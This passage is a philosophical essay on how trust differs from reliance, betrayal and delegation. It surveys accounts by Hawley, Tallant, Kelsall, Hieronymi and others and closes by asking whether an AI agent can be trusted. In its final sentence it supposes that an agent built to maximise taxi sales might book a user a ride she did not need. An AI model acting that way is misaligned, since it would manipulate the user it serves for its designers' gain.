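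Tallant's story about a gambler avoids this problem. Mark, who is nearly broke, bets everything on Ash, an outsider in a race who has sincerely declared that he is there to win. Mark thinks a win unlikely but not impossible, and the odds are good. He relies on Ash as Ines relied on the shutter when she ordered a taxi on a 20 per cent chance, but it would be strange to say he trusts Ash to win. Hawley could reply that an athlete who talks like this commits himself only to trying. Tallant thinks the only reason to reinterpret Ash's words is to save the theory, but most of us would not accuse a losing runner of breaking his word.

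Hawley's definition of distrust also needs repair. In Tallant's earlier paper *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), Ethel is going on holiday and two good friends, Alice and Alistair, each offer to water her plants. She chooses Alistair because he has been having a hard time and needs a reason to get out of the house. Ethel believes that Alice made a sincere commitment but does not rely on her to meet it, so by Hawley's definition Ethel distrusts Alice. Tallant proposes counting non-reliance as distrust only when it comes from doubts about the other person. He also wants to say that Ethel trusts Alice even though she is not relying on her for anything, which raises the question of whether trust is a form of reliance at all.

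### Believing that someone ought to act

By 2022 Tallant had replaced commitments with a broader notion. On his revised account, one person trusts another to do something if and only if:

- she believes that he ought to do it;
- she believes that he would do it if called upon.

Tallant claims that this definition has an advantage because "ought" has several senses. Tom ought morally to knock, because he promised. A sound ladder ought to take Ines's weight, in the sense that we should expect it to. People say they trust ladders as well as friends, and Tallant can explain both uses with his single definition. A moral "ought" gives moral trust, and a predictive "ought" gives predictive trust. The detective trusted Smith only in the predictive sense, so she was wrong about him without being betrayed.

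Predictive trust also differs from reliance. Someone may rely on an old car to get her home while only hoping it will make it, and so not trust it in any sense. Or she may trust a shelf to hold a vase but put the vase somewhere else because it looks better there.

Hawley had already argued against tying trust to obligation. In her example, two armed strangers meet in a desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows there are no rules. Each has a moral obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has made any commitment, even a tacit one. Hawley concludes that it would be inappropriate for either to trust or distrust the other on this point. A traveller who lets the other live has not shown herself trustworthy, and one who shoots has not shown herself untrustworthy, though she has many vices.

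Tallant answers that even if trust would be inappropriate in the desert, it can still occur there. One traveller trusts the other, wisely or not, if she believes that the other ought not to shoot and relies on her not to. Tallant is right that trust can occur where it is inappropriate, since a definition of trust need not say when people should trust. But his reply doesn't answer Hawley's last observation. If one traveller shot the other, we would call her a murderer before we called her a traitor, and an account based on moral obligation should explain why.

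Tallant's definition also has trouble with a more ordinary case. Ines believes that Tom ought not to steal her bicycle, and she believes that he won't, because she has chained it up with a lock he cannot break. Both of Tallant's conditions seem to hold, but she may have bought the lock because she does not trust him. The definition requires two beliefs but does not connect them. Paul Faulkner's account of what he calls affective trust, described in the Internet Encyclopedia, connects them by requiring the trustor to expect that the other ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. Tallant could adopt this for moral trust, but it would bring back a requirement about motives, which the accounts based on commitments and obligations did not need.

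Tallant's definition of distrust is less persuasive. He proposes that a person distrusts someone if she thinks he ought to do something and finds it unclear whether he would. Tallant wants to capture the unease of wondering whether someone will do what he ought to, and to exclude cases where we are certain that he won't. But suppose a new neighbour, about whom Ines knows nothing, promises to take in her post. She thinks he ought to do it and has no idea whether he will. On this definition she distrusts him, even though she hasn't yet formed an opinion of him.

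### Tom before and after his promise

The accounts mostly agree about the shutter and the knock. They differ over a case between the two, in which Ines has told Tom that his shutter wakes her but he has promised nothing.

| Account | Tom knows nothing | She tells him; he promises nothing | He promises to knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | No trust: she relies on his habits | Trust, if she now relies on his goodwill | Trust, unless she relies only on his wish to keep a customer |
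| Jones (1996) | No trust: he cannot be moved by a thought he does not have | Trust, if she is optimistic that it will move him | Trust, on the same condition |
| Holton | No trust, unless she is ready to feel betrayed | Depends on what she is ready to feel | Trust, if she is ready to feel betrayed |
| Pettit | No trust | Trust, if she told him to give him a reason | Trust, if she shows her reliance for that purpose |
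| Hawley | No trust | No trust, unless she takes his response as a commitment | Trust |
| Tallant | Predictive trust | Predictive trust, and moral trust if she thinks he now ought to open | Moral trust |

In the middle column, Tom can be considerate or inconsiderate, but it is doubtful whether he can betray anyone. If he decides to open late and forgets to warn Ines, she might well say, "You knew I was counting on you." He could fairly reply, "I never said I'd do it." Hawley's account explains why his reply has force, while Baier's and Jones's explain why Ines's complaint has some too. Baier originally wrote that the trusting person can be betrayed "or at least let down", and "let down" seems the better description here. Perhaps reliance does not become open to betrayal at any sharp point, and a promise only makes the grievance stronger and easier to prove.

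The accounts also differ on the last column, depending on why Ines expects Tom to keep his promise. Suppose she thinks that he dislikes her but would never break his word. Baier would have trouble counting this as trust, because Ines doesn't expect any goodwill, but for Hawley it is a clear case of trust. Hawley's verdict seems better, since Tom would wrong Ines by staying in bed whether or not he liked her.

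### Experiments on betrayal aversion

If betrayal is a distinct injury, people might demand better odds before taking a risk on a person than before taking the same risk on chance. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested this with students in the United States in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004). A participant could choose a safe option that gave her and another player 10 units of money each, or a risky one that gave them either 15 each or 8 for her and 22 for the other player.

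Bohnet and Zeckhauser varied who or what decided the outcome, and whether a second player existed:

- In the trust game, the other player chose between the equal split and the selfish one.
- In the risky dictator game, the other player received the same payments, but chance decided.
- In the decision problem, chance decided and there was no other player.

Each participant stated her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of the good outcome at which she would take the risk. If the real probability was at least that high, she got the gamble, and otherwise she got the safe payment. In the trust game, the real probability was the share of second players who had chosen the equal split. Under these rules she did best to state her true minimum.

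The possible gain is 5 and the possible loss is 2, so by Coleman's rule someone who cared only about her average winnings should accept any probability above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The average answer was roughly a third in both conditions where chance decided, and a little over half in the trust game. Someone who is neutral about risk but asks for 50 per cent behaves as if the other player's selfish choice were as bad as losing 5 units, 3 more than she actually loses. Dislike of ending up with less than the other player does not explain the gap between the trust game and the risky dictator game, because both had the same unequal payments.

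In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig, Herrmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People again generally asked for a higher probability when a person decided the outcome than when chance did.

In later experiments, reported in *Betrayal Aversion Versus Principled Trustfulness*, Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning (2012) told participants the odds and asked whether they would take the risk. When the odds were slightly worse than even, more people were willing to risk money on a stranger than on a lottery with the same chances, the opposite of what betrayal aversion predicts. One explanation is that people feel they ought to treat a stranger as decent, and that refusing would insult him. Asking people to name a probability instead may hide this motive, because they never have to turn a particular person down.

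Some of the extra probability that people demand in a trust game may reflect uncertainty about the other player rather than fear of betrayal. Many people dislike ambiguity, meaning unknown odds, and the odds that a stranger will act decently may seem harder to judge than those of a random draw. In *Trust as a Decision Under Ambiguity*, Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker (2019) measured this dislike separately from people's beliefs about others and found that those with more of it were less willing to trust.

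Together, the experiments make it likely that people care about more than the money and the odds when another person decides the outcome. They do not show that a single motive explains this, and the motives they suggest can lead people to opposite choices.

The results cannot show which philosophical account is right, because the betrayal test concerns whether a feeling of betrayal would be fitting, while the experiments measure how much people will give up to avoid a bad outcome that someone else has chosen. The second player in the trust game was an anonymous stranger who had promised nothing. Hawley could say that the participants never trusted him and that they disliked being exploited by someone who owed them nothing. A large effect would therefore not refute her, and neither would the absence of one, since Ines may be so sure of Tom's promise that she never thinks of asking for better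 odds.

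## Whether trust needs choice, or dependence at all

Ethel had two friends willing to water her plants, and she seems to trust the one she turned down. If she does, people can trust someone without relying on them. People also rely on those they distrust, sometimes because there is nobody else. Five cases, arranged from the freest choice to the most constrained, show how far trust can be separated from reliance, counting on and delegation.

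### From a friend to an order

Ines would trust her old friend Leila with her savings or her house keys, but at the moment she needs nothing from Leila and has given her nothing to look after. She is not relying on Leila, counting on her or delegating anything to her, yet most people would say that she trusts her. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a structure of beliefs and goals. Ines has a high opinion of Leila but no goal for which she needs her, so on their account she lacks part of what trust requires. Her attitude fits Gambetta's definition, because she thinks Leila very likely to behave well, but not Coleman's, which requires her to have placed a bet. Baier, Holton and Hawley all make reliance part of trust, so they would have to deny that Ines trusts Leila with money she has not lent her.

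They could reply that everyone needs something from a friend. Kirton (2018) uses "dependence" in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* to mean needing something in order to function and live well. He argues that trust matters to people in the way it does because they need secure attachments and a group to belong to. In that sense, Ines may depend on Leila even when Leila has no task to do. But this does not explain how Ines can trust her with an imaginary loan.

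Ines's taxi to the airport crosses a bridge she has never noticed. She relies on the bridge without counting on it or delegating anything to it. Castelfranchi and Falcone apply trust to instruments and technologies as well as people, so she could trust a bridge. She doesn't trust this one, because she has no beliefs about it and has neither estimated how likely it is to hold nor decided to bet on it. An inspector who certified the bridge without looking could betray her, though the bridge itself could not. Baier allows for trust without awareness, so she could say that Ines trusts the inspector, but Hawley could not, because Ines has no beliefs about the inspector's commitments.

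Ines takes a taxi home, though she could have caught the bus. The driver once overcharged her by making a long detour. She follows the route on her phone and expects him to take the direct route because he can see her doing it. So she relies on him, counts on him and has delegated the driving to him. For Coleman this is trust, because it is an acceptable bet. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that she has little trust in the driver but enough in the arrangement, since they treat confidence in surveillance as a kind of trust. On Hawley's definitions she distrusts him, because she thinks he is committed to taking the direct route but she relies on her phone to keep him to it.

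Barnoy's *Trustless strategic communication* describes a real case of this kind. A municipality built a school near high-voltage power lines, and a parent found that the distance was 45 metres instead of the 65 in the official plans. Many parents refused to enrol their children. The municipality invited the government regulator to install a radiation sensor with public live readings, set up a system to suspend school if radiation rose too high, and gave an independent expert the power to demand further measures. Within weeks enough parents had enrolled their children, though they still insisted that they did not trust the municipality or the mayor. They presumably trusted the regulator and the expert to some extent, so the monitoring may have changed whom they had to trust without removing the need for trust.

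The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether monitoring someone past some threshold rules out trusting them. The reason for the monitoring probably matters, rather than the amount. Ines might follow another driver's route on her phone out of curiosity and still trust him. She distrusts this driver because she would expect him to take a detour if her phone died.

In the next case, Ines falls ill on an island with one surgeon, and she will probably die without an operation. She depends on him strongly, relies on him and, if she expects to recover, counts on him. By consenting she also delegates, though the alternative is terrible. She should consent because there is no other surgeon, but she might still consider him excellent or suspect that he drinks. Castelfranchi and Falcone can distinguish her opinion of him from her choice to consent, because they treat evaluation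 and decision separately. Under Coleman's rule, she should place trust in him even at poor odds. Because he has undertaken to treat her, he would betray her by operating drunk, even if she had feared he might.

Finally, Ines's manager orders her to hand the figures for a report to Karl, a colleague she thinks careless, though she would rather do them herself. Some workplaces give a similar order when they require staff to use AI. If Ines's own chapter needs the figures, she relies on Karl, but she does not count on him to get them right. The manager made the choice, so it is more accurate to say that he delegates to Karl through her. By Norman and Reed's principle that whoever acts through another has acted himself, the manager must also answer for the handover. He cannot make Ines think well of Karl by ordering her to.

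| Case | Relations other than trust | Layered view | Calculative view | Betrayal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila, from whom she needs nothing | None | A good evaluation, but no goal, decision or act | Trust for Gambetta; no bet for Coleman | No trust, because no reliance |
| The unnoticed bridge | Reliance | No trust: no evaluation | No trust: no estimate and no bet | None in the bridge; for Baier, perhaps some in its inspector |
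| The driver she watches | Reliance, counting on, delegation | Little trust in him, enough in the arrangement | An acceptable bet, so trust for Coleman | Distrust for Hawley |
| The only surgeon | Reliance; counting on, if she expects success; delegation with one tolerable option | Depends on her opinion of him | For Coleman, trust even at poor odds | Trust, if she relies on his goodwill or commitment |
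| Karl, by order | Reliance, if she needs the figures; the manager delegates | No trust in his care | Handing over beats disobeying, whatever she thinks of him | Distrust for Hawley, if she thinks he is committed but checks his work |

### Confidence and trust

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that choice separated trust from a more common attitude, which he called confidence. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), he explains that people are confident that politicians will try to avoid war and that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them. They mostly ignore the possibility of disappointment, because it is remote and they would not know what else to do. Someone who leaves home every morning without ever considering taking a weapon is showing confidence in this sense. Trust involves choosing to do something despite a risk, such as buying a used car or leaving a babysitter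 alone with a child.

The two attitudes lead to different reactions when things go wrong. If a car mounts the pavement and hits Ines, she will blame the driver or bad luck. If the used car she bought breaks down, she may also blame herself. Luhmann connects this with a distinction between dangers, which threaten people whatever they do, and risks, which exist only because someone decided to act. The distinction does not depend on how probable the harm is.

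Confidence and trust can turn into each other. Elections may turn confidence in politicians into trust, because voters can choose, but trust turns back into confidence when people come to think voting changes nothing. Anyone who takes part in an economy must have confidence in money, but needs trust to invest it in one way rather than another. A patient can see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable, which is a matter of confidence in the medical system, or as a risky choice, which is a matter of trust. So for Luhmann, whether Ines trusts the island's surgeon depends partly on whether she sees herself as choosing him.

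A 2001 article in The Hedgehog Review instead reserves trust for dealings with people whose actions one cannot predict, such as strangers. On that view, Ines has confidence in Tom because she knows his habits, and needs trust only with people she cannot predict. This makes it hard to count trust in an old friend as trust.

Luhmann also assumes that a person who trusts has seen the risk and decided to take it. Frederiksen tested this assumption in an interview study, *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, and concluded that trust and risk are better understood as different ways of seeing other people and managing uncertainty than as parts of a single decision. His interviewees worked to contain risk so that they could go on trusting. The handbook chapter *Risk and Trust* (2012) describes a similar division among philosophers. Some follow Hobbes in seeing trust as an assessment of risk, and others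 see it as an alternative, in which people rely on someone out of habit or for social or moral reasons. If Frederiksen is right, a wife who has never wondered whether her husband will collect the children may trust him more than a wife who has weighed the risk that he won't.

### Reliance that nobody has noticed

Luhmann's concept of confidence covers both things people have never noticed and things they know about but never think could fail. In *Trust and Power* he describes the most basic confidence as part of the horizon of daily life rather than "an intentional (and hence variable) component of experience". It helps to separate these two kinds of unaware reliance before asking whether either is trust.

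Suppose the radio reports cracks in the canal bridge. If Ines has never noticed that her taxi crosses it, she will do nothing. If she has seen the bridge every week but never imagined that it could collapse, she will ask the driver to go another way, because the news upsets her assumption that the bridge would hold. In the first case she had made no assumption about the bridge.

In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to argue that people must take a trusting stance before they can form justified beliefs at all. They take this stance toward their own senses, objects and the environment, and what they acquire through it makes reasoning and inquiry possible. Trust of this kind cannot result from weighing evidence about the trustee, because weighing evidence already requires it. Coliva also treats this trust as primitive and does not define it in terms of goodwill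 or commitment.

This is a good reason to reject the claim that trust always involves a choice between considered alternatives. A small child trusts her father before she can consider alternatives. But even hinge trust is part of a person's outlook. It may describe how Ines treats roads and solid ground in general, and so explain why she sits calmly in the taxi. It does not follow that she trusts this bridge in particular, any more than she trusts one bolt in its underside. She relies on the bolt, because she would fall if it gave way, but that is not evidence of any attitude towards it.

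Betrayal complicates the matter when people are involved. If Ines learned that the inspector took a bribe to certify the bridge, she could fairly feel betrayed, even though she had never thought about him. Perhaps she trusted public officials in general, and he abused that trust. Or perhaps people can betray those who never trusted them, and the inspector did so by failing in a duty that protects everyone who crosses the bridge. The second explanation seems better, because he would have done just as much wrong to a passenger who thought all officials were crooks.

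### When there is only Tom

On the fifth trip, a court has summoned Ines as a witness, so she cannot cancel. Her alarm is broken, she has a 0.2 chance of waking unaided, and she gives Tom only 0.5, because he has been ill. With the earlier values of €100 for catching the flight and −€300 for oversleeping, her expected results in euros are:

- on her own: 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 300 = −220;
- with Tom: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100.

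She should ask him, although 0.5 is well below the 0.75 she would require if she were free to stay at home. (If she might also wake by herself on a morning when Tom fails, asking him looks better still.) She would be right to ask anyone for whom

100*p* − 300(1 − *p*) > −220

which is true whenever *p* is above 0.2. The stakes have dropped out of the decision. Ines faces the same gain and the same loss whatever she does, so she only has to find the better chance.

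In everyday speech, we would say Ines is counting on Tom without trusting him enough. Strictly speaking, she is only knowingly relying on him, because at even odds she can hope he will come through but can't expect him to.

For Coleman, trust is simply placing a bet. On this view, Ines would trust a man with a 21 per cent chance of turning up if she were desperate enough, and people would become more trusting as their alternatives got worse. Castelfranchi and Falcone avoid this result because her evaluation of Tom stays at 0.5 while her need for him grows. But "enough" then has to mean enough for a decision she could have declined, since 0.5 is more than enough for the one she actually faces.

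The fifth trip fits neither of Luhmann's categories. Ines has considered her alternatives and knows the risk, so she does not have what Luhmann calls confidence. But he also holds that trust is needed only where a bad outcome would make the person regret her action. If Tom stays in bed, Ines will regret being in this position, but she won't regret having asked him.

Whether Ines has delegated her waking to Tom depends on what kind of constraint removes a choice. She could have gone to bed and hoped for the best, but she compared that with asking Tom and preferred to ask him. A preference between two bad options is enough for Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions. A driver who hands his keys to an armed robber also decides to do so. But if Ines had reached the island's surgeon unconscious, she would have made no decision, so she would have relied on him without delegating anything. And where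 a rule forbids the alternatives, as with Karl, someone else may have done most of the deciding.

A choice with one tolerable option can still be delegation, but it reveals much less about the person making it. When Ines left a working alarm on the shelf, anyone who knew her values could infer that she gave the shutter at least a 97.4 per cent chance. When she asks Tom on the fifth trip, they can infer only that she gives him more than a 20 per cent chance. Barnoy lists acting under constraint, with no viable alternative, among the ways people come to cooperate without trust.

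Ines also has more reason to take precautions than someone who could stay at home, because that person would decline if they doubted Tom. Raising the chance that he does his part from 0.5 to 0.75 would be worth €100 to her, so she might pay for his cough medicine or ask his wife to wake him.

### Reasons to rely and reasons to trust

Ines's poor alternatives give her a reason to rely on Tom, but they are not evidence that he will knock. This difference made Marušić doubt that trust is a kind of reliance. In *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, he concludes that trust is instead a belief held from the participant stance. On this view, trust is one ground for relying on someone, and people can have other grounds.

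Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, had defended a similar view. Her argument has three steps:

- a person cannot believe something for reasons that she does not take to bear on its truth;
- the value of trusting Tom has no bearing on whether he will knock;
- so if fully trusting him includes believing that he will knock, Ines cannot fully trust him because trust would be valuable.

She adds that the more a person needs such reasons in order to rely on someone, the less that person trusts them. In her main example, a man and a woman agree in the morning to meet for dinner. He then hears that her friends are celebrating that night at her favourite restaurant, and he is no longer sure that she will come. He decides to go anyway. When she arrives and he tells her this, his doubt may bother her more than his decision impresses her.

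Suppose Ines believes that Tom has committed himself to knocking but doubts that he will, and her sister offers her €500 to leave the job to him. She accepts and goes to bed. If trust is reliance together with a belief in someone's commitment, Ines now trusts Tom because she was paid to. It seems more natural to say that she merely relies on him. A defender of Hawley could reply that trust requires Ines to rely on Tom because she is confident that he will keep his word. But then that confidence would be what distinguishes trust from a paid gamble, as Marušić and Hieronymi maintain.

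Holton replies with an example from a drama exercise. A person stands in a circle of people, closes her eyes, is dizzy from spinning, and has to fall backwards into their arms. Holton thinks she can decide to trust them even if she is very unsure that they will catch her. Hieronymi answers that there are two different cases. The person may ask herself whether she trusts these people, find that she does, and dismiss her remaining fear as irrational. Or she may stay in doubt and fall because it will be good for the group. Hieronymi calls the second case entrusting, and thinks it is less than full trust.

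Hieronymi does not deny that people call entrusting "trust". If the dinner guest had stood her friend up several times before, we would say that he had decided to trust her, since entrusting was the most she could reasonably expect. Hieronymi offers her account as a refinement of ordinary usage, so it cannot show that ordinary usage is mistaken. Her account is most convincing when no action is called for. An accused friend who says, "I'm innocent, trust me," wants to be believed, and she will notice if someone only gives her the benefit of the doubt by acting as though she were innocent.

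### Trust that never becomes reliance

Thompson (2017), in *Trust without Reliance*, had challenged the standard view that trust is reliance plus some other factor. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, replaces that view with a definition that keeps Hawley's idea of commitment but doesn't require reliance. Slightly simplified, Ines trusts Tom to knock if she believes he would keep a commitment to knock if she relied on him to keep it. Kelsall adds that people always trust someone in some role, such as friend, spouse or employee, and that the role determines which motives they can expect. He uses "trusting reliance" for what Hawley called trust.

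He supports the distinction with four cases:

- Cat sitter: Sarah knows two equally willing and competent friends, and asks the one who lives on her street. She relies only on him, but she trusts Anna, who lives in the next town, just as much.
- Enemy cat sitter: Anna is now Sarah's mortal enemy, but loves cats so much that she would look after this one perfectly. Sarah trusts her with the cat and with nothing else.
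- Regulation: an authority must treat three organisations alike. One of them is untrustworthy, so it regulates all three tightly. It trusts the other two, though it does not rely on their good behaviour.
- Cheating: Susan has been unfaithful to Sam. They stay together, and he does not check up on her, but he has serious doubts. He relies on her without trusting her.

The example includes an enemy to answer the objection that Sarah trusts Anna only in the general way that people trust their friends, and does not trust her to do anything in particular. Sarah has no general trust in an enemy, so her trust must concern the cat.

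The infidelity case instead shows reliance on a commitment without trust. Kelsall uses it against the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who regards relying on someone in the face of doubt as an especially substantial form of trust. If she is right, Kelsall argues, Sam trusts Susan as soon as he stops himself from checking her phone, and trusts her most when his doubts are greatest. But couples usually say that trust is lowest just after the betrayal and returns slowly. Kelsall cites studies in which people explained that they had stayed for the sake of their children, their faith or the hope of forgiving later, and measured their trust by how strongly they wanted to monitor their partner. This evidence about how people in that position use the word "trust" favours Kelsall, but McGeer could accept it and reply that they undervalue what they are doing.

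J. Adam Carter objected that an unfaithful partner might equally say, with gratitude, "You trusted me without believing in me." Kelsall thinks that Susan can be grateful for Sam's reliance at first and still complain, after years of good behaviour, that he does not trust her. This seems right, because she would be unlikely to complain if his reliance were the trust she wanted.

Defenders of reliance can reply to the cat sitter case that Sarah would trust Anna if she needed her, just as a glass in a cupboard would break if dropped. But we call the glass fragile while it is still in the cupboard, and Sarah can likewise tell Anna, "I do trust you, he just lives closer." People can also give trust as a reason for relying on someone. Domenicucci and Holton point out that "I trust you. You can look after the cat" makes sense, while "I rely on you. You can look after the cat" sounds like a mistake.

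Kelsall's definition also handles the case of Ines's bicycle, which was a problem for Tallant. Ines believes that Tom ought not to steal it and that the lock will stop him. We find out whether she trusts him by imagining that she relies on his commitment instead of the lock. If she thinks he would then take the bicycle, she does not trust him. But the definition may make trust too common. Although Ines has never met the taxi drivers of Lima, she probably believes that most of them would keep an agreement to drive her somewhere, so by this definition she trusts thousands of strangers. Kelsall could accept this consequence as harmless, since people do say that they trust taxi drivers.

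Betrayal is harder for Kelsall to explain, because a person who only believes that someone would keep a commitment has given him nothing to break. Kelsall answers that people become open to betrayal through trusting reliance, and that trust merely inclines them to rely in this way. He gives up the idea that a betrayer betrays trust itself, but he can then explain the fifth trip. Tom promised to knock, and Ines relied on the promise while doubting it. If he can't be bothered to get up, he betrays her, even though her trust in him fell short. By the betrayal test, her reliance would have counted as trust merely because it would be fitting for her to feel betrayed.

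In *The Many Facets of Trust*, Baratella, Amaral and colleagues argue that trust does not include reliance, because someone who relies on another can keep looking for evidence of reliability, while someone who trusts cannot. At most this shows that people can rely without trusting, which Baier and Hawley already accept. Baratella and colleagues are more convincing when they separate trust from delegation. A tennis fan can trust Roger Federer to play well at Wimbledon, and have a goal that depends on Federer playing well, without having assigned him any task.

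### A state and an activity

Kirton suggests that both sides have described something real, but that they use "trust" for different things. One is the activity of relying on someone, and the other is a state of mind, which he calls assurance. English has a different verb form for each. "I'm trusting Tom to wake me" describes what Ines is doing tonight, and "I trust Tom" describes how she regards him, including on nights when she has no flight. She can therefore say without contradiction that on the fifth trip she is trusting Tom to wake her even though she distrusts him.

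The distinction also changes the account of distrust. Hawley defines distrust as not relying on someone who has a commitment, but this doesn't cover Ines's distrust of Tom, because she does rely on him. For Kirton, distrust is wariness, the opposite of assurance, and a wary person may or may not rely. Kirton's account also allows for someone who is undecided. If trust were reliance that another can betray, and distrust were the corresponding refusal to rely, Ines would have to either trust or distrust the new neighbour who has promised to take in her post. But she may have no opinion yet, whether or not she relies on the neighbour to do it.

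Someone who thinks trust requires reliance could keep Hawley's definition of trust and give up her definition of distrust. Tallant's repair is similar, since he counts non-reliance as distrust only when it comes from doubts about the person. This would answer Kirton's points about wariness and uncertainty. It would not help with Leila or the second cat sitter, because both cases involve trust without reliance. The defender would have to say that "trust" means something different in those cases, and so accept Kirton's distinction.

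The remaining dispute is over which sense matters more. McGeer admires the person who relies in spite of doubt, and Hieronymi replies that people do this in the hard case, not the best one. McGeer and Hieronymi may be answering different questions. Tom will have a chance to prove himself only if Ines relies on him, and he can reasonably ask her to. He can also want her to stop doubting him, but she cannot do that just because he asks.

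## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

On Ines's sixth trip, Tom is away, so she turns to an AI agent on her phone. The agent runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and it can operate her alarm, calendar, email and taxi app. She types that her flight leaves at seven and that she has to be on it. The agent replies that it will take care of it and lists its plan: check the flight at four, sound the alarm at five, and have a taxi at the door by twenty past. It does all of this, and she catches the plane.

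Ines relied on the agent and counted on it. She has a new clock on the shelf, so she also delegated the task. The delegation was open because she specified the result and left the agent to find the means. Philosophers disagree about whether she trusted it. Some hold that a machine can only be reliable. Others would say she trusted it if she judged it competent and likely to act, or if she went to sleep without thinking about it again.

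### Why a machine might only be reliable

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people like Ines merely rely on AI. Ryan was responding to a group of experts set up by the European Commission, who had written that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the people and institutions behind it.

Ryan finds five elements in theories of trust. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes he is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what he does. She may also feel betrayed if he fails, and she expects him to act out of goodwill or because of a commitment to their relationship. AI can meet the first three conditions, which are enough if trust is a calculated bet. But Ryan thinks such a bet is only reliance. He borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people who see the same record should agree about how reliable someone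 is, but may still differ over whether to trust him. For example, former enemies can make peace despite a terrible record. A defender of the calculated-bet view could answer that the enemies have considered more than the record, including what each would now lose by fighting.

Ryan's case therefore rests mainly on goodwill and responsibility. He argues that nothing matters to a system that cannot feel anything, so the thought that Ines is counting on it cannot motivate it. To be responsible, it would have to understand what she expects, be free to refuse, and be a suitable target for blame.

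One of his examples comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and the robot will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that the robot has not betrayed him, because its program prevented it from doing anything else. But perhaps Tom, given the state of his brain at five in the morning, could not have got out of bed either, and Ines would still blame him. Blame more likely depends on whether someone can recognise reasons and act on them.

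*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) describes the reliance-only view as the prevailing one among philosophers and reports a different argument for it, made by Fossa. Fossa argues that people can choose between competing purposes, whereas designers set the purposes of artefacts. Tom could have put his sleep before Ines's flight, so she can hold him to account for his choice. On Fossa's view, a machine that fails has only malfunctioned.

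Ryan restricted his argument to narrow AI (systems for specific or limited tasks) because he regarded more general systems as speculative. An agent that plans a whole morning from one sentence doesn't fit that description well. He also said that machines give responses programmed in advance, but nobody wrote Ines's plan in advance. His point about feeling still holds, because an agent can handle many kinds of task without any of them mattering to it.

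Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) make a more recent version of the argument about robots. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* lists conditions for trust between people that robots fail to meet. The parties must engage with each other, the trustee must be capable of betrayal, the trustor must submit to the trustee's judgement, and each must be able to make claims on the other. They say it would be absurd to demand that a robot treat you as you deserve.

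For the condition about judgement, Wacquez and colleagues draw on the philosopher Lars Hertzberg. When he relies on someone, Hertzberg writes, he looks down from above and continues to judge the other's actions. When he trusts someone, he looks up from below, and "I let him be the judge of my actions." Talk of probabilities leaves out something in this contrast, but the contrast is less damaging to trust in AI than it seems. Someone who asks a language model whether her letter is unfair, and rewrites it because the answer is yes, has let the system judge her. Wacquez and colleagues could reply that the system has no point of view for her to submit to. If so, that lack rules out trust, even though her own attitude may be just what Hertzberg describes.

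Their condition about betrayal is also too demanding. They say betrayal involves both self-interest and an intention to harm, but Tom would betray Ines if he stayed in bed because he couldn't be bothered to get up, even though he meant her no harm.

### Trust as a judgement about the machine

Castelfranchi and Falcone's layered account allows for trust in machines because it applies to tools as well as people. Ines has to believe that the agent is able and disposed to wake her, and a machine can be disposed to do something without intending to do it.

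The best argument for this view is that Ines faces much the same problem with the agent as with Tom. She can't be sure what either will do, each has some discretion, and she needs to know where each might fail. She should download her boarding pass if the phone might lose its signal, and give the agent the local time if it tends to confuse time zones. To choose the right precaution, she needs the same distinction between internal and external trust that she used to decide whether to give Tom a key or his apprentice a reminder.

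Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, applied the model to software agents well before people could talk to them in ordinary language. Researchers call this topic e-trust, meaning trust in digital environments, where someone may not know whether she is dealing with a person or a program. Durante distinguishes three ways of securing a result that depends on someone else, using the example of a music producer and a band. The producer can sign a contract that compensates her if the band doesn't appear, make the band mime to a recording so that a bad night can't spoil the concert, or let them play live, which requires her to trust them. Ines could similarly insure her ticket, or lock the alarm so that the agent can't change it. She needs trust, in Durante's sense, when she leaves the agent free to adjust her morning schedule.

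According to Durante, people who think that only reliance applies to artificial agents treat predictability as an absolute value and a human relationship as necessary for trust. On the opposing view, interactions between agents always have some unpredictable outcomes, so nobody can demand complete predictability. On this view, it makes sense that Ines chose the agent over an alarm clock. The clock is more predictable, but it would wake her at five even if the airline had cancelled her flight.

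Recent engineering research uses *trust* in this sense. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats it as a context-specific judgement about whether relying on another actor is warranted. The trustor may be a programmer who can inspect and reject an agent's code, an organisation whose shared software the code will affect, or another AI agent.

Ryan would say that this is still only reliance. He would be partly wrong, because Ines may think highly of the agent and use her clock anyway. But her high opinion of the agent does not prove that it owes her anything.

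Simion and Kelp, whose theory Donati describes, try to supply the missing obligation without attributing human motives to machines. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil the obligations that come from a thing's function. That function can come from the designer's intentions or from the reliable performance that keeps people using the thing. The obligations vary with the use, so a system that decides on mortgages may need to explain its refusals, while a diagnostic system may not need to give explanations that patients could not follow.

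This standard is useful for assessing AI, but an "obligation" of this kind is closer to the way a sound ladder ought to hold Ines's weight than to what Tom owes her. The designers' intentions are also a poor guide to what would serve her. If they wanted the agent to sell as many taxi rides as possible, it might fulfil its function perfectly by booking her a ride she did not need.

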